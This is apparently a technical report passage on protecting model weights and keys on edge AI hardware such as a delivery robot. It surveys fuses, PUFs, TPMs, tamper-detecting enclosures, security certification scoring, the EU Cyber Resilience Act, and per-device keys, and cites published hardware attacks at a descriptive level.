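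A closed debug port keeps out a passer-by with a cable and forces a thief to find another way in. It adds almost nothing to the price, but whoever builds the finished product has to set the fuses correctly, because mistakes are permanent. In *Unable to burn SecurityMode fuse on Jetson Orin NX*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, a developer had disabled debugging but could not set the last fuse, which blocks most later fuse changes.

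Closing the JTAG port also makes it harder to find out why a returned device failed. AMD's *JTAG Port Disable (Passive)* (2025) explains that designers using AMD's reprogrammable chips can close the port permanently or use a setting that closes it after each start. NVIDIA's *Enabling JTAG Support on Secure Targets* describes a special boot configuration that reopens the port on the car version of the Thor chip. On Jetson computers, the boot ROM checks the signature on such configurations. If the car version also checks signatures, someone who steals the manufacturer's signing key could reopen the port.

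A single fuse protects poorly against fault injection, because one misread bit could reopen the port. According to the datasheet, as quoted by Ledger Donjon, the RP2350 microcontroller therefore stores eight copies of each critical flag and treats the flag as set if at least three copies are set. A fault would have to clear six copies to make a set flag read as unset. The chip also reads a known value close to each important setting, and a wrong result indicates a disturbance in the power supply.

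Attackers got around both measures. Raspberry Pi explains that the fuse memory can keep returning the last value it read if its power drops. Aedan Cullen used this to make the chip read the known value instead of its settings. The check passed, and that value happened to leave debugging on. Ledger Donjon's laser attack on the improved revision changed the circuit that overrides the debugging lock, so the eight copies made no difference.

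The chip's glitch detectors and random delays make attacks harder, although Hextree found that an attacker can measure the delays through a side channel. Such measures are still worth including in a cheap chip if together they force an attacker to use a well-equipped laboratory.

Fuses can also store keys, but an attacker with laboratory access may be able to read them. IOActive's microscope method combines two neighboring bits, so a pair reads as 1 if either bit is 1. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each bit of a key as either 01 or 10. Both pairs then read as 1, so the method reveals nothing about the key. This doubles the memory the key needs, and an attacker who finds a way to separate the two bits could still read the key.

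### Keys from manufacturing variations

A physically unclonable function (PUF) generates a key from tiny differences between chips of the same design each time the device starts, so the key doesn't have to be stored permanently. Control Paths' *FPGA Security Features* (2025) describes two versions in products on sale. AMD's uses differences in signal delay, and Microchip's uses the pattern of 0s and 1s that memory cells take on at power-up.

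The pattern varies slightly between starts, so the chip uses helper data to correct errors. This simplified example recovers one bit of a key.

- In the factory, three memory cells start as 101. The manufacturer wants the key bit to be 1 and writes it three times, as 111.
- The two patterns differ only in the middle position, so the helper data are 010. The device can store them openly.
- On a later start, one cell has changed and the pattern is 100. The chip flips the position marked in the helper data and gets 110.
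- Most of these bits are 1, so the key bit is 1.

Someone who reads the helper data learns that the cells normally start as either 101 or 010. If both are equally likely, this reveals nothing about the key bit.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) protects against a thief who copies the robot's storage or examines the processor while it is off. It needs no battery, and the manufacturer only has to enroll each chip once. It is less effective against an attacker who can study the running chip in a laboratory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that the chip still has to move the secret over internal wires and hold it in registers, where fine probes or a laser may be able to read it.

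The AMD and Microchip products are field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits a customer can configure after manufacture with a design file called a bitstream. A company can build a small AI model directly as a circuit, so the bitstream may be worth stealing. Oesch and colleagues consider encrypted and authenticated bitstreams useful against attackers who control the software or have captured the device. But this encryption doesn't cover weights that the circuit loads separately from external memory.

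The encryption that protects an FPGA's configuration file, or bitstream, can fail completely. The Starbleed attack, published in 2020, broke both the secrecy and the authenticity of bitstreams on Xilinx's 7-Series and Virtex-6 chips. The attacker needed access only to the configuration interface. The flaw was in the silicon, so Xilinx could not patch chips it had already sold. Other FPGA families may not have this flaw, but device manufacturers have to check each one.

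### Secure elements and TPMs

Secure elements and Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) usually keep keys on a separate chip. TPMs have long been common in laptops. sigma star's *TPM on Embedded Systems* (2026) describes how they are spreading to embedded Linux devices, partly because of EU law.

The main advantage of a separate chip is that it can use a key without releasing it. When the delivery robot must prove its identity, the main processor sends data to the chip and gets a signature back. Someone who copies all of the robot's storage and main memory still doesn't have the attestation key. An attacker who controls the main processor can request signatures, but only while they have access to the chip.

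In June 2026, Infineon announced a TPM for the Jetson Thor, with a reference design for robot makers (Infineon, 2026). The company says the TPM can store the keys to proprietary AI models. Infineon gives no price but estimates that the chips in a humanoid robot cost about $500 in total, so the TPM is unlikely to be a large expense. The robot maker also has to find board space for it and write the software that uses it.

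These chips resist most attackers who have captured a device, but some with laboratory access have succeeded. *Securing Soft IP Cores in FPGA based Reconfigurable Mobile Heterogeneous Systems* (2019) describes an attack presented at the Black Hat conference in 2010. The attacker dissolved a chip's outer shell with chemicals, removed layers of protective wiring and read secrets from the internal connections with tiny needles. If every device has its own key, such an attack exposes only one key. The EUCLEAK attack on Infineon's chips required less damage.

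Jetson computers can also use a TPM without an extra chip. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* describes a program that provides the same functions inside OP-TEE, the Jetson's TEE. When NVIDIA announced the feature, it promised "enhanced protection against unauthorized access and tampering". The firmware TPM has no wires for an attacker to tap, but it is only as secure as the TEE it runs in. Researchers who broke into the security processor on AMD chips obtained the complete contents of the firmware TPM running on it.

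### Following a model key through the device

A secure element can keep a signing key inside, but it has far too little memory and computing power to hold and run a large model. If its link to the main chip carried 20 megabits per second, moving an 8 GB model across once would take about 53 minutes, and a language model has to read nearly all of its weights for each word. The main chip therefore has to decrypt and run the model, so it needs the decryption key.

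An article on edge AI by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, describes a product that stores its application in flash, encrypted and tied to one device. A trusted program verifies the application, decrypts it and loads it into main memory. This protects against a thief who copies the flash, but once the application is loaded, the model's secrecy depends on the processor and its memory.

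If the delivery robot had to start without a network and kept its model key in a separate TPM, the key and the weights would be exposed in different ways at each step.

1. While the robot is off, the encrypted model is in flash and the key is in the TPM. An attacker has to open the TPM or find a side channel.
2. As the robot starts, its software sends the TPM hashes of each boot stage. The TPM releases the model key only if they match the approved software. An attacker can try to defeat secure boot with a fault or send the TPM false hashes.
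3. The key travels over the circuit board to the main processor. Anyone who taps the wires can read it unless the two chips encrypt the exchange.
4. The TEE uses the key to decrypt the model. Side channels or flaws in the secure world's software may expose the key.
5. The weights go into main memory. The Jetson encrypts them again with a different key, but on a device without memory encryption, an attacker can freeze the memory chips and read the weights.
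6. The GPU reads the weights and fills the KV cache. Emissions may reveal some of these data, and hardware faults can corrupt them.

The wires between the chips are an easy target because many TPMs use a simple, slow connection. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch et al., 2021) cites attacks in which researchers read the disk encryption key of Windows computers from these wires. Current TPMs can encrypt the exchange, but Dell quotes a security company's finding that Windows doesn't set this up, in its response to this research. A robot maker that writes the boot software can turn the encryption on.

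Encrypting messages between the processor and the TPM protects against an attacker who only listens. The OSFC talk summary *Protecting TPM Commands from Active Interposers* explains that an attacker can still compromise TPMs on modern servers by using an interposer, a device placed on that connection, to alter or drop messages. The equipment costs less than $30. The speaker proposes securing the connection with an identity built into the processor. In May 2026, the group behind the TPM standard released a draft of its *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers*. Delivery robots have the same weakness, and they lack the physical security of a guarded data center.

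False hashes are a separate problem. A TPM adds each hash to its record of the start-up with the formula

new record = Hash(old record, measurement)

Software can't undo a step in the TPM's record, which returns to zero only when the TPM resets. But the TPM records only what it receives over its wires. If an attacker resets only the TPM while altered software keeps running, then sends the TPM the hashes of the approved software, the record looks correct. *Securing Soft IP Cores* treated such resets as impossible from TPM version 1.2 onward. But in *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) consider separate TPMs inherently insecure for recording what a device has started.

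Dell repeats Microsoft's advice to require a PIN at start-up in addition to the TPM. This works for a laptop, but a delivery robot usually has nobody nearby to type the PIN. The manufacturer's server can instead send the TEE an encrypted key after attestation, so that the key doesn't cross the board in readable form. But the robot then cannot start without a network connection, and a TPM that has received false hashes will sign a false report. Apple avoids the exposed wires on the board by putting the Secure Enclave on the main chip.

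Oesch and colleagues discuss a design in which a TEE handles the keys and an FPGA runs the model. The connection between them needs encryption and authentication. Attestation has to cover both chips, because checking only the processor doesn't show what the FPGA is running.

### Protecting the whole computer

A casing that detects intrusion can protect the wires and memory chips as well as the keys. The simplest version has a switch that opens with the lid. Staat and colleagues describe such a switch in the machines that hold customers' keys for Amazon's cloud, where opening the lid causes the keys to be erased. Dell offers similar detection on its business PCs as a defense against TPM wiretapping. Switches are cheap and stop a passer-by who unscrews a panel, but a thief who has studied an identical robot may be able to cut through the casing away from the switch.

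Manufacturers can also fill the space around a circuit board with hard resin, a technique called potting. The resin slows down anyone trying to attach a probe and shows marks from the attempt. It also makes repairs very difficult and can trap heat. Potting alone does not erase any stored data, so an owner with time and solvents can keep trying to remove the resin.

A mesh, which is a thin conductive track wound around the electronics, gives stronger protection. A circuit constantly measures the track's resistance or capacitance and erases the keys if drilling changes the measurement. The IBM 4767, an add-in card that stores and uses cryptographic keys, has a mesh as well as voltage and temperature sensors. Such a device can resist an attacker with a laboratory. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the main US standard. They knew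 of no public break of these four, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. They expect that a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

Staat and colleagues write that IBM's manufacturing process involves several intricate steps and intensive quality control. Nobody can reseal an opened mesh, so if a fan inside it fails, the owner has to replace the whole unit.

The sensors also need a battery, because an attacker could otherwise switch the device off before opening it. Even a brief loss of power has to count as tampering, since the attacker could have altered the sensors while they were off. A robot stored in a warehouse until its battery runs flat could therefore lose its keys.

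#### Enclosures without a battery

A physically unclonable function (PUF) can remove the need for a battery while the device is off by deriving the key from the electrical properties of the mesh. Drilling through the mesh changes those properties, so the device can no longer rebuild the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) recommends exploring this approach for AI chips.

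Temperature also changes the measurements, so the device has to correct small differences. In the three-cell example, the majority vote corrects one wrong bit whether heat or a drill caused it. The enclosure may therefore fail to detect a fine enough needle. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) calls this trade-off a dilemma. Petrie and Aarne add that deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks on a running device. Active sensors can react within milliseconds.

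#### Radio waves instead of a mesh

Staat and colleagues tested a cheaper way to monitor a whole metal case. Antennas inside it send and receive radio waves, which reflect off everything in the case. Opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting a probe changes the signal. A few antennas can cover a large space, and a technician can record a new reference signal after a repair.

In tests, a robot pushed needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm inside. In a running server, where fans and temperature changes disturbed the signal, it reliably detected a needle 1 mm thick at a depth of 40 mm over ten days. An undetected needle might therefore reach a board close to the casing. The system may also have blind spots, and it needs a battery. A delivery robot shakes, flexes and heats up in the sun, so its radio signal would probably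 vary more than the server's.

#### Heat and cables

AI computers are harder to enclose than devices that only store keys. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies cooling and fast data connections as obstacles, because both have to pass through the protective boundary. Petrie and Aarne discuss data-center chips that give off up to 1,200 watts. The Jetson Thor is limited to 130 watts, about a ninth of that, so a sealed metal casing that conducts heat outward is more realistic for it than for those chips.

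The robot's camera and motor cables still have to run outside the enclosure, so an attacker could feed false images into a camera cable without triggering any sensor inside.

Locks and seals are the cheapest protections, and checking the seals every night helps against tampering by passers-by. But Petrie and Aarne report that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, so a seal that looks intact doesn't prove that nobody has opened the robot.

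### False alarms and deliberate triggers

False alarms that are rare on each device can be frequent across a large fleet. If each of 10,000 robots has one false alarm every 50 years, the manufacturer has to deal with 200 a year, or about four a week. If thieves open ten robots in the same year, 95 percent of the alarms are false. Less sensitive sensors would cause fewer false alarms but make it easier for an attacker to tamper with a device undetected.

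The consequences of a tamper alarm depend on how the device stores its keys. Xilinx (2020) describes an FPGA that keeps a key in battery-backed memory, and the manufacturer can replace this key remotely over an untrusted network. A false alarm that erased the key would put the device out of service until the manufacturer had checked the device and sent a new key. The FPGA can also respond to tampering by permanently disabling its decryption circuit with a fuse. A device that depends on an encrypted design would then need a new chip.

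An attacker may also trigger the alarm on purpose to disable the device. Someone holding a heart monitor can simply smash it, so key erasure makes little difference there. The danger is greater if the trigger is harder to notice or works on many devices at once. Heating the casing might set off a temperature sensor without leaving a mark. On the Xilinx chip, logic inside the FPGA can blow the fuses, so an intruder who gained control of that logic over the network could permanently disable every device in the fleet.

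A designer can reduce this danger by ensuring the safety function needs no secrets. A heart monitor could erase its AI model and network credentials, and a simple circuit could still sound an alarm if the pulse stops. The delivery robot's independent motion controller could also brake without any of the agent's keys.

Stopping in the middle of a road is still dangerous, so the robot might delay erasing its keys until it reaches the curb. A delay gives an attacker time to extract the keys, but drilling into a moving robot is hard. The robot could therefore erase its keys immediately when parked and wait a few seconds when driving, provided that its speed reading comes from inside the protected casing.

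Petrie and Aarne also describe responses that destroy the chip, including a voltage surge and a material that burns it. They want to prevent anyone from using a data-center AI chip after removing its controls. These methods would be hard to justify for a medical device or a robot among pedestrians, because the damage from a false alarm would be irreversible and the burning material could injure someone.

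### What common hardware provides

The table compares typical hardware. The phone is an iPhone, and the microcontroller is the RP2350.

| Hardware | Where it protects keys | Memory | If someone opens the case | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson AGX Thor | Fuses and the TEE, or an optional TPM | Encrypted by default, with no integrity check | The robot maker has to add a response | Large, mostly outside the TEE |
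| Phone with a security processor | Secure Enclave on the main chip | Integrity tree for the Enclave's memory only | Keys remain, so repair is possible | Medium-sized, outside the Enclave |
| Microcontroller | Fuse memory, with glitch detectors | Working memory on the chip | The product maker has to add a response | Very small |
| AMD or Microchip FPGA | PUF, with battery-backed memory on some models | External memory needs separate protection | Optional sensors and key erasure | Small, as a circuit |
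| IBM 4767 | Inside a mesh | Inside the mesh | Erases keys | None |
| Payment terminal | Battery-backed memory behind switches and a mesh | Small protected area | Erases keys | None |

Payment terminals show that tamper response is practical in a mass-market device. They protect the keys that encrypt customers' PINs and give off little heat, and a shop can replace a terminal that has erased its keys. Staat and colleagues cite cases in which attackers still manipulated PIN entry devices to copy card data and PINs. A robot that runs a language model needs much more memory and cooling than a terminal, and it is harder to replace when it stops in the street.

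On the Jetson, the robot maker has to turn on many protections, but not memory encryption. NVIDIA's *Memory Encryption* explains that the boot loader reports whether memory encryption is active, so the robot maker can check this after each update. Secure boot requires the robot maker to create signing keys and blow fuses. The Thor accepts up to 16 signing keys and can revoke 15 of them, which helps if someone steals one. Storage encryption is also optional. According to NVIDIA's *Disk Encryption*, the TEE generates the disk passphrase at each start, and NVIDIA's tools come with a sample key that the robot maker has to replace.

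A robot maker could add a TPM with an encrypted connection and a switch that detects when the casing is opened, without redesigning the computer. These would protect the attestation key and the depot credentials from most passers-by and many thieves. An owner who wants the model can still try to reach the memory of a running robot through an unprotected part of the casing. To prevent that, the maker would have to enclose the processor, memory and TPM in a mesh, with a battery and a way to remove the heat. If a component then failed, the whole computer would have to be replaced.

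## What do security certificates and laws require?

The strictest security certificates require a chip to withstand attackers with a well-equipped laboratory, but mostly small security chips earn them. The usual certificate for a TEE covers software attacks. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to protect those products in proportion to the risk, but does not prescribe a physical test.

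### How evaluators score an attack

Many of these certificates build on the Common Criteria, an international standard for testing product security. The manufacturer states what its product protects and against which attackers. It often adopts a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for one type of product. An independent laboratory then attacks the product, and a certification body reviews the findings.

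Almost any product fails against an attacker with unlimited time and money, so the laboratory scores the effort each attack takes. It gives points for developing the attack and adds points for repeating it on another device with the first attacker's instructions. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lists the current points for security chips.

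| Factor | Points for developing the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under an hour 0, under a day 1, under a week 2, under a month 3, over a month 5, over four months 6 | 0, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 5, experts in several fields 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 2, sensitive 4, critical 6, known to a few individuals 9 | 0, 2, 3, 5, impractical |
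| Access to samples | Under 10 samples 0, under 30 1, under 100 2, over 100 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Equipment | None 0, standard 1, specialized 3, bespoke 5, several bespoke kinds 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Open samples | Not needed 0, restricted 2, sensitive 5, critical 9 | Does not apply |

Open samples are special versions of the product on which the laboratory can run its own test code or switch off countermeasures. Equipment costing up to €10,000 usually counts as standard, and equipment above €200,000 as bespoke. A chip package that is hard to remove can add a few points for access.

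The laboratory adds the points in both columns for each attack, and the successful attack with the lowest total determines the product's rating. A total of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with Basic potential, 21 to 24 means Enhanced-Basic, 25 to 30 means Moderate, and 31 or more means High.

The following is an illustrative, unofficial score for Ledger Donjon's electromagnetic attack on a MediaTek phone chip. It assumes that public information and fewer than ten phones were enough for the attack.

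| Factor | Developing the attack | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About three months (5) | Less than a day, including taking out the phone's main board (3) |
| Expertise | Expert (5) | Proficient (2) |
| Knowledge of the product | Public (0) | Public (0) |
| Access to samples | Fewer than 10 (0) | Fewer than 10 (0) |
| Equipment | Specialized (3) | Specialized (4) |
| Open samples | Not needed (0) | Does not apply |
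| Total | 13 | 9 |

The sum is 22, which falls in the Enhanced-Basic range, but it depends heavily on the equipment rating. ENISA lists electromagnetic fault injection workstations as specialized equipment but tells laboratories to base the rating mainly on price. If an attacker could build the same setup for less than €10,000, it might count as standard equipment, which would lower the total to 18 and the rating to Basic. The manufacturer can challenge such judgments before certification. If the manufacturer and the laboratory can't agree, the certification body decides.

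### Shared secrets and the scoring method

An attack's score depends heavily on whether devices share a secret. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) scores a generic glitch that gets past secure boot at 20 points if the attacker has to repeat it on every device, but at 13 if it exposes a shared key that lets anyone load firmware on all the devices. ENISA gives no points for repetition once an attacker has extracted a master key common to all devices.

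The same reasoning could apply to the model weights, which are identical on every delivery robot. If Ledger's attack gave access to the weights, and the evaluators treated them like a master key, the attack would score 13 points instead of 22.

The scoring method comes from the smart card industry, and O'Donoghue (2026), in *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, argues that it fits TEEs poorly. O'Donoghue chairs the attack experts' group at GlobalPlatform, the industry body that publishes TEE specifications. Smart cards often share keys, so losing one key can be catastrophic for a whole class of cards. A TEE usually has its own key, so a physical attack breaks only one device unless it reveals an easy way to attack others. TEE evaluators are therefore much more interested in remote attacks.

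This argument works well for the robot's attestation key, but not for its shared model. Because of the shared model, the robot resembles a smart card more than it does the devices O'Donoghue describes.

The total score also combines the two phases, so a fleet owner can't tell from it how hard an attack is to repeat. An attack with 18 points for development and 4 for repetition scores 22, as does one with 13 and 9. The first is harder to develop, but once someone publishes the instructions, it is a greater danger to a fleet of thousands of robots because it is easier to repeat.

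The method also assumes that the attacker can obtain the product and work on it for as long as needed. This is true of an owner or a thief, but it overestimates the access a passer-by has. The general Common Criteria method, which the smart card version replaces, gives up to 10 points for a limited window of opportunity.

### What each scheme tests

FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, mainly requires specific protections and does not add up points for attacks. It has four levels of physical security:

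- **Level 1** requires production-grade components and no special protection against tampering.
- **Level 2** adds tamper evidence, such as a seal or an opaque coating.
- **Level 3** requires a strong enclosure that erases unprotected keys when someone opens a cover. The manufacturer also has to deal with abnormal voltages and temperatures.
- **Level 4** requires the module to detect penetration from any direction and erase its keys. It also has to protect against fault injection.

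A cryptographic library can pass FIPS 140-3 validation as a software module without any physical protection. A robot maker who sees "FIPS 140-3" in a data sheet should therefore check what the certificate covers and at which level.

Eurosmart, which represents the digital security industry, announced an updated version of the main Common Criteria profile for security chips in *BSI-CC-PP-0084-V2-2026 and BSI-CC-PP-0125-2026* (2026). Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified the profile, which describes a tamper-resistant chip with its own processor and memory. Four chip and card makers sponsored the work, so companies that sell such chips helped write the requirements for them.

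ENISA's list of attacks that laboratories must consider for such chips includes probing and rewiring the circuits, disabling sensors, injecting faults and measuring side channels. At AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding level of vulnerability testing, a chip passes only if it resists attackers with High potential. Testing a new chip from scratch at this level should take about three person-months. GlobalPlatform's profile for secure elements requires the same level, and Spain's National Cryptologic Centre (2025) certified version 2.0 of the profile in November 2025.

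According to slides by Chavers, GlobalPlatform's profile for TEEs requires them to resist attacks that score below 21 points. Lavatelli describes this level as Enhanced-Basic potential. By that description, it is higher than known attacks on a phone's main operating system require but lower than what secure elements have to withstand. The profile covers threats that an attacker can carry out through software, without damaging the device.

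| | Certified TEE | Certified secure element |
|---|---|---|
| What the laboratory tests | An isolated part of a larger processor, with its software | A small separate chip, often with its software |
| Attackers it has to resist | Enhanced-Basic potential | High potential |
| Attacks that must fail | Those that score below 21 | Those that score below 31 |
| How the attacker reaches the target | Through software | Through software or physically, including by opening the chip |
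| What it would mean for the delivery robot | Malware in Linux should not be able to read the TEE's keys | An owner with a laboratory should not be able to extract the attestation key |

The thresholds differ by ten points, and the laboratories also test for different kinds of threat. A TEE may therefore meet the requirements for its certificate even though an attacker can extract its keys with a voltage glitch.

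PSA Certified is a scheme for the root of trust in IoT chips. Level 1 relies on a questionnaire, and the higher levels involve laboratory tests.

At Level 2, a chip must resist attacks of up to 15 points. The attacker may use physical methods to develop an attack but not to repeat it, so a glitch counts only if it exposes a secret that makes other devices easy to attack. Levels 3 and 4 allow physical methods for both developing and repeating an attack, and raise the limit to 20 and 24 points.

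GlobalPlatform's generic glitch attack scores 20, so a Level 3 chip has to withstand it. GlobalPlatform gives an attack that needs two glitches a score of 23, although its own table of points gives 21. Both scores are above the Level 3 limit, so a chip could be broken by such an attack and keep its certificate. Laser attacks will also usually score at least 21. A robot maker concerned that an owner with time and tools might attack the chip should therefore prefer Level 4.

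Manufacturers can also obtain a Level 2 certificate with an added secure element. PSA Certified says this option provides some physical protection without the cost of an external chip.

Most PSA certifications now use SESIP, GlobalPlatform's method for evaluating IoT platforms. SESIP's five levels mainly indicate how thoroughly a laboratory tested the manufacturer's claims, and manufacturers can choose whether to claim resistance to physical attackers. Even the highest level can apply to a product that contains no hardware. O'Donoghue's slides on software-only evaluation, for example, refer to a SESIP 5 evaluation of pKVM, the Android hypervisor that isolates virtual machines.

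### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected hardware and software on the EU market. It excludes type-approved cars and medical devices, which have their own rules. Manufacturers must assess a product's risks, considering where people will use it and what it must protect. They must then prevent unauthorized access, protect the confidentiality and integrity of data, and limit the product's attack surface, including its external interfaces.

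The Act's essential requirements do not mention fault injection, side channels or memory probing. But a delivery robot works among strangers, so its maker could hardly justify leaving a debug port open. Whether the robot also has to withstand a voltage glitch depends on the risk assessment. A maker might reasonably conclude that protecting customers' camera images from thieves requires encrypted storage and a well-protected key, but not a mesh around the whole computer.

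For most products, including a typical delivery robot, the manufacturer may carry out the conformity assessment itself. The Act sets stricter procedures for two groups of products, which it calls important and critical. The European Union's *Annex IV Critical Products with Digital Elements* (2024) lists three critical categories:

- hardware devices with security boxes, such as the modules that store cryptographic keys for banks
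- smart meter gateways and other devices for advanced security purposes
- smart cards and similar devices, including secure elements

Bauer Group's *Product Lists (Annex III & IV)* places tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers in the upper class of important products, not among critical products. An outside body must be involved in assessing them. The Commission can require critical products to obtain a European security certificate. Until it does, they follow the same third-party procedures as the upper class of important products, according to *Critical product with digital elements*.

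Whether a product counts as critical depends on its core function. The robot's core function is delivering parcels, so containing a secure element does not make it critical. The strictest rules therefore apply to the chip that protects the attestation key, but not to the computer that runs the agent. Certification schemes are also adapting to the Act, and Eurosmart is preparing another revision of the security-chip profile to include the Act's essential requirements.

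The Act entered into force on December 10, 2024. Under the timetable adopted that year, most of its requirements apply from December 11, 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 11, 2026. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation. The reporting duty also covers products they sold earlier.

The Act requires manufacturers to report active exploitation, which it defines as a malicious actor's use of a vulnerability without the permission of the system's owner. If a thief glitches a stolen robot, the manufacturer has to report it once there is reliable evidence. The duty would probably not apply if the owner glitches the robot to copy the model, because the owner has given permission, even if the attack works on every robot of that type.

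Faults in a boot ROM are harder to deal with because the manufacturer can't fix them with an update. If a product no longer meets the Act's requirements, the manufacturer has to make it comply, withdraw it or recall it. It is unclear whether authorities would demand a recall over an attack that requires opening each robot. That would probably depend on what an attacker could do with one robot and whether that endangers anyone else.

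A delivery robot may also count as a machine under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which is due to apply from January 20, 2027. This law comes closer to requiring tamper evidence, because manufacturers must protect hardware that gives access to safety-critical software against deliberate corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of interventions in that hardware. These requirements would matter for a controller that limits the robot's speed, but they would do little to keep the model secret, since the regulation is about physical safety.

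### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies to a specific version and configuration of a product. The chip's supplier also gives instructions for secure use, and a robot maker who ignores them may lose the protection that the laboratory tested.

The evaluation also reflects the attacks known at the time. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists a Thales product whose certificate is valid from February 2026 to February 2031, although attack methods may change considerably in five years. When France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI (2020), approved minor changes to the TEE profile, it warned that a certified product's resistance declines over time. Only a new evaluation or continued surveillance can maintain confidence in the product.

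Evaluators can also miss a weakness present from the start, as they did with the EUCLEAK flaw in Infineon's chips. Three person-months of testing is substantial, but a determined researcher can spend longer on one chip.

Cheaper tools can lower an attack's score without any change to the chip. Suppose the easiest attack on a chip scores 31 points and requires bespoke equipment in both phases. If that equipment becomes cheap enough to count as specialized, the attack loses 4 points and the chip's resistance drops from High to Moderate. Scores also fall as techniques age, because laboratories stop awarding points for inventing a technique after a date set by the certification bodies. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new factor in the time needed to find and exploit a software vulnerability. Agents could also shorten the analysis of start-up code that precedes many physical attacks.

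The agent is usually outside the evaluation. PSA Certified tests the root of trust and treats application software as out of scope. Evaluators assume that the attacker already runs code in the normal world, where the robot's camera software and most of its model would be. A good result therefore means that the keys should stay protected if Linux is compromised, but the evaluation doesn't cover whether the GPU keeps the weights secret or computes the right motor commands.

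Certifying the whole computer might not solve this. sec-certs' *Protection Profile for General Purpose Computing Platform, Version 1.0* lists physical attacks and side channels as threats, but it also assumes physical protection and requires only the lowest level of vulnerability testing. A delivery robot's own casing would have to provide that protection, and the certificate would not cover the casing.

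## What limits the damage when one device is broken?

The damage stays small if a broken device holds nothing that works on other devices and its owner can cut it off quickly. Giving every device its own keys achieves much of this, but it doesn't protect the shared model, because nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. Oesch and colleagues point out that a TEE's isolation doesn't protect the rest of the fleet once one device is broken.

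### One secret for the whole fleet

A physical attack has a one-time development cost and a smaller cost for each device attacked. As an invented example, suppose an attacker spends $50,000 working out how to extract a key from the delivery robot, then $500 on each robot, including obtaining it. The fleet has 10,000 robots, and access to each is worth $1,000 to the attacker.

| | All robots share one key | Each robot has its own key |
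|---|---|---|
| Robots to open for access to the whole fleet | 1 | 10,000 |
| Cost of access to the whole fleet | $50,500 | $5,050,000 |
| Robots to open before the attack pays off | 1 | 100 |

If access to a robot is worth only $100, the attack on the shared key costs $50,500 and still brings in $1 million. With separate keys, the attacker loses $400 on every robot.

The model doesn't fit this pattern. If a copy of the weights is worth $2 million, opening one robot pays off in both cases.

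When devices share a key, breaking one device can expose the data on all of them. In Secret Network, a blockchain service designed for confidential data processing, all validators, the computers that process transactions, keep the same master key in their TEEs. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one validator's TEE and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network.

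The WireTap researchers obtained a similar secret from the service's test network by a different method. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they got a signing key in less than 45 minutes, then joined the network with a forged attestation and received its secret seed. Attestation was the network's only means of distinguishing their machine from an honest one.

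### Keys, releases and expiry dates

The manufacturer can give each robot its own attestation key, storage key and depot credentials in the factory. It can also calculate these keys from a master secret and the robot's serial number, so that it doesn't have to store 10,000 sets. Anyone who obtained the master secret could calculate the whole fleet's keys, so no robot should ever hold it.

Separate keys add little work when the manufacturer distributes the model. It can encrypt an 8 GB model once, then encrypt the 32-byte model key separately for each robot, which adds 320 kilobytes for the whole fleet. But every robot then holds the same model key, so an attacker who extracts it from one robot can decrypt every copy of the file. Encrypting the model differently for each robot would produce 80 terabytes of files and add little protection, since every file would still contain the same weights.

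The server should release the model key only after attestation. The RATS architecture by Birkholz and colleagues describes this pattern and defines three roles, which *TEE Anchor* also uses. The attester is the device that provides evidence about itself, the verifier checks that evidence, and the relying party acts on the result. On the delivery robot's network, the relying party is the manufacturer's key server. Even after a positive result, the server can apply its own rules, such as refusing a robot that its owner has reported stolen or one that requests its key from two countries on the same day.

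If a robot restarts in an underground car park, it has to wait for a connection unless it stores the key where a thief could extract it.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a stolen token works. If the depot's tokens last 24 hours and the server stops renewing a robot's token once the owner reports the robot stolen, the thief loses access within a day of the report. If nobody reports the theft, a thief with the attestation key can keep renewing the token. A 24-hour lifetime also locks out a legitimate robot that has been offline for more than a day.

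Revocation works faster, but only if whoever checks a credential has a current list of revoked ones. As part of TEE.fail, researchers built a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel revoked the key in November 2025 and asked everyone who verifies attestations to refresh their lists. The sample verification program that came with the bot used an old stored list, so it kept accepting the fakes.

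An offline device can't check whether another device's credentials were recently revoked. Suppose an apartment building's electronic lock opens for delivery robots but has no internet connection. The lock can't receive a notice that robot 417 was stolen last night, but it can reject an expired token if it has a reliable clock.

Rollback prevention keeps old flaws from returning by making the robot refuse firmware older than its stored minimum version. The robot should raise that minimum only after a new version has started successfully, because otherwise a faulty update could leave it with no firmware it can run. Oesch and colleagues want the same protection for the model, its settings and the software around it, all listed in an approved manifest. An offline robot stays vulnerable until it reconnects and receives the fix.

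### What stays off the robot

The robot could drive with a small local model and send harder questions to a larger model in a data center, so that a thief can't copy the larger model's weights from the robot. Someone who steals the robot then gets the small model and an access token that the server can cancel. Until the server cancels the token, the thief could use it to query the larger model and train an imitation on the answers, so the server should also limit the number of queries. Without a connection, the robot has to rely on the small model or park.

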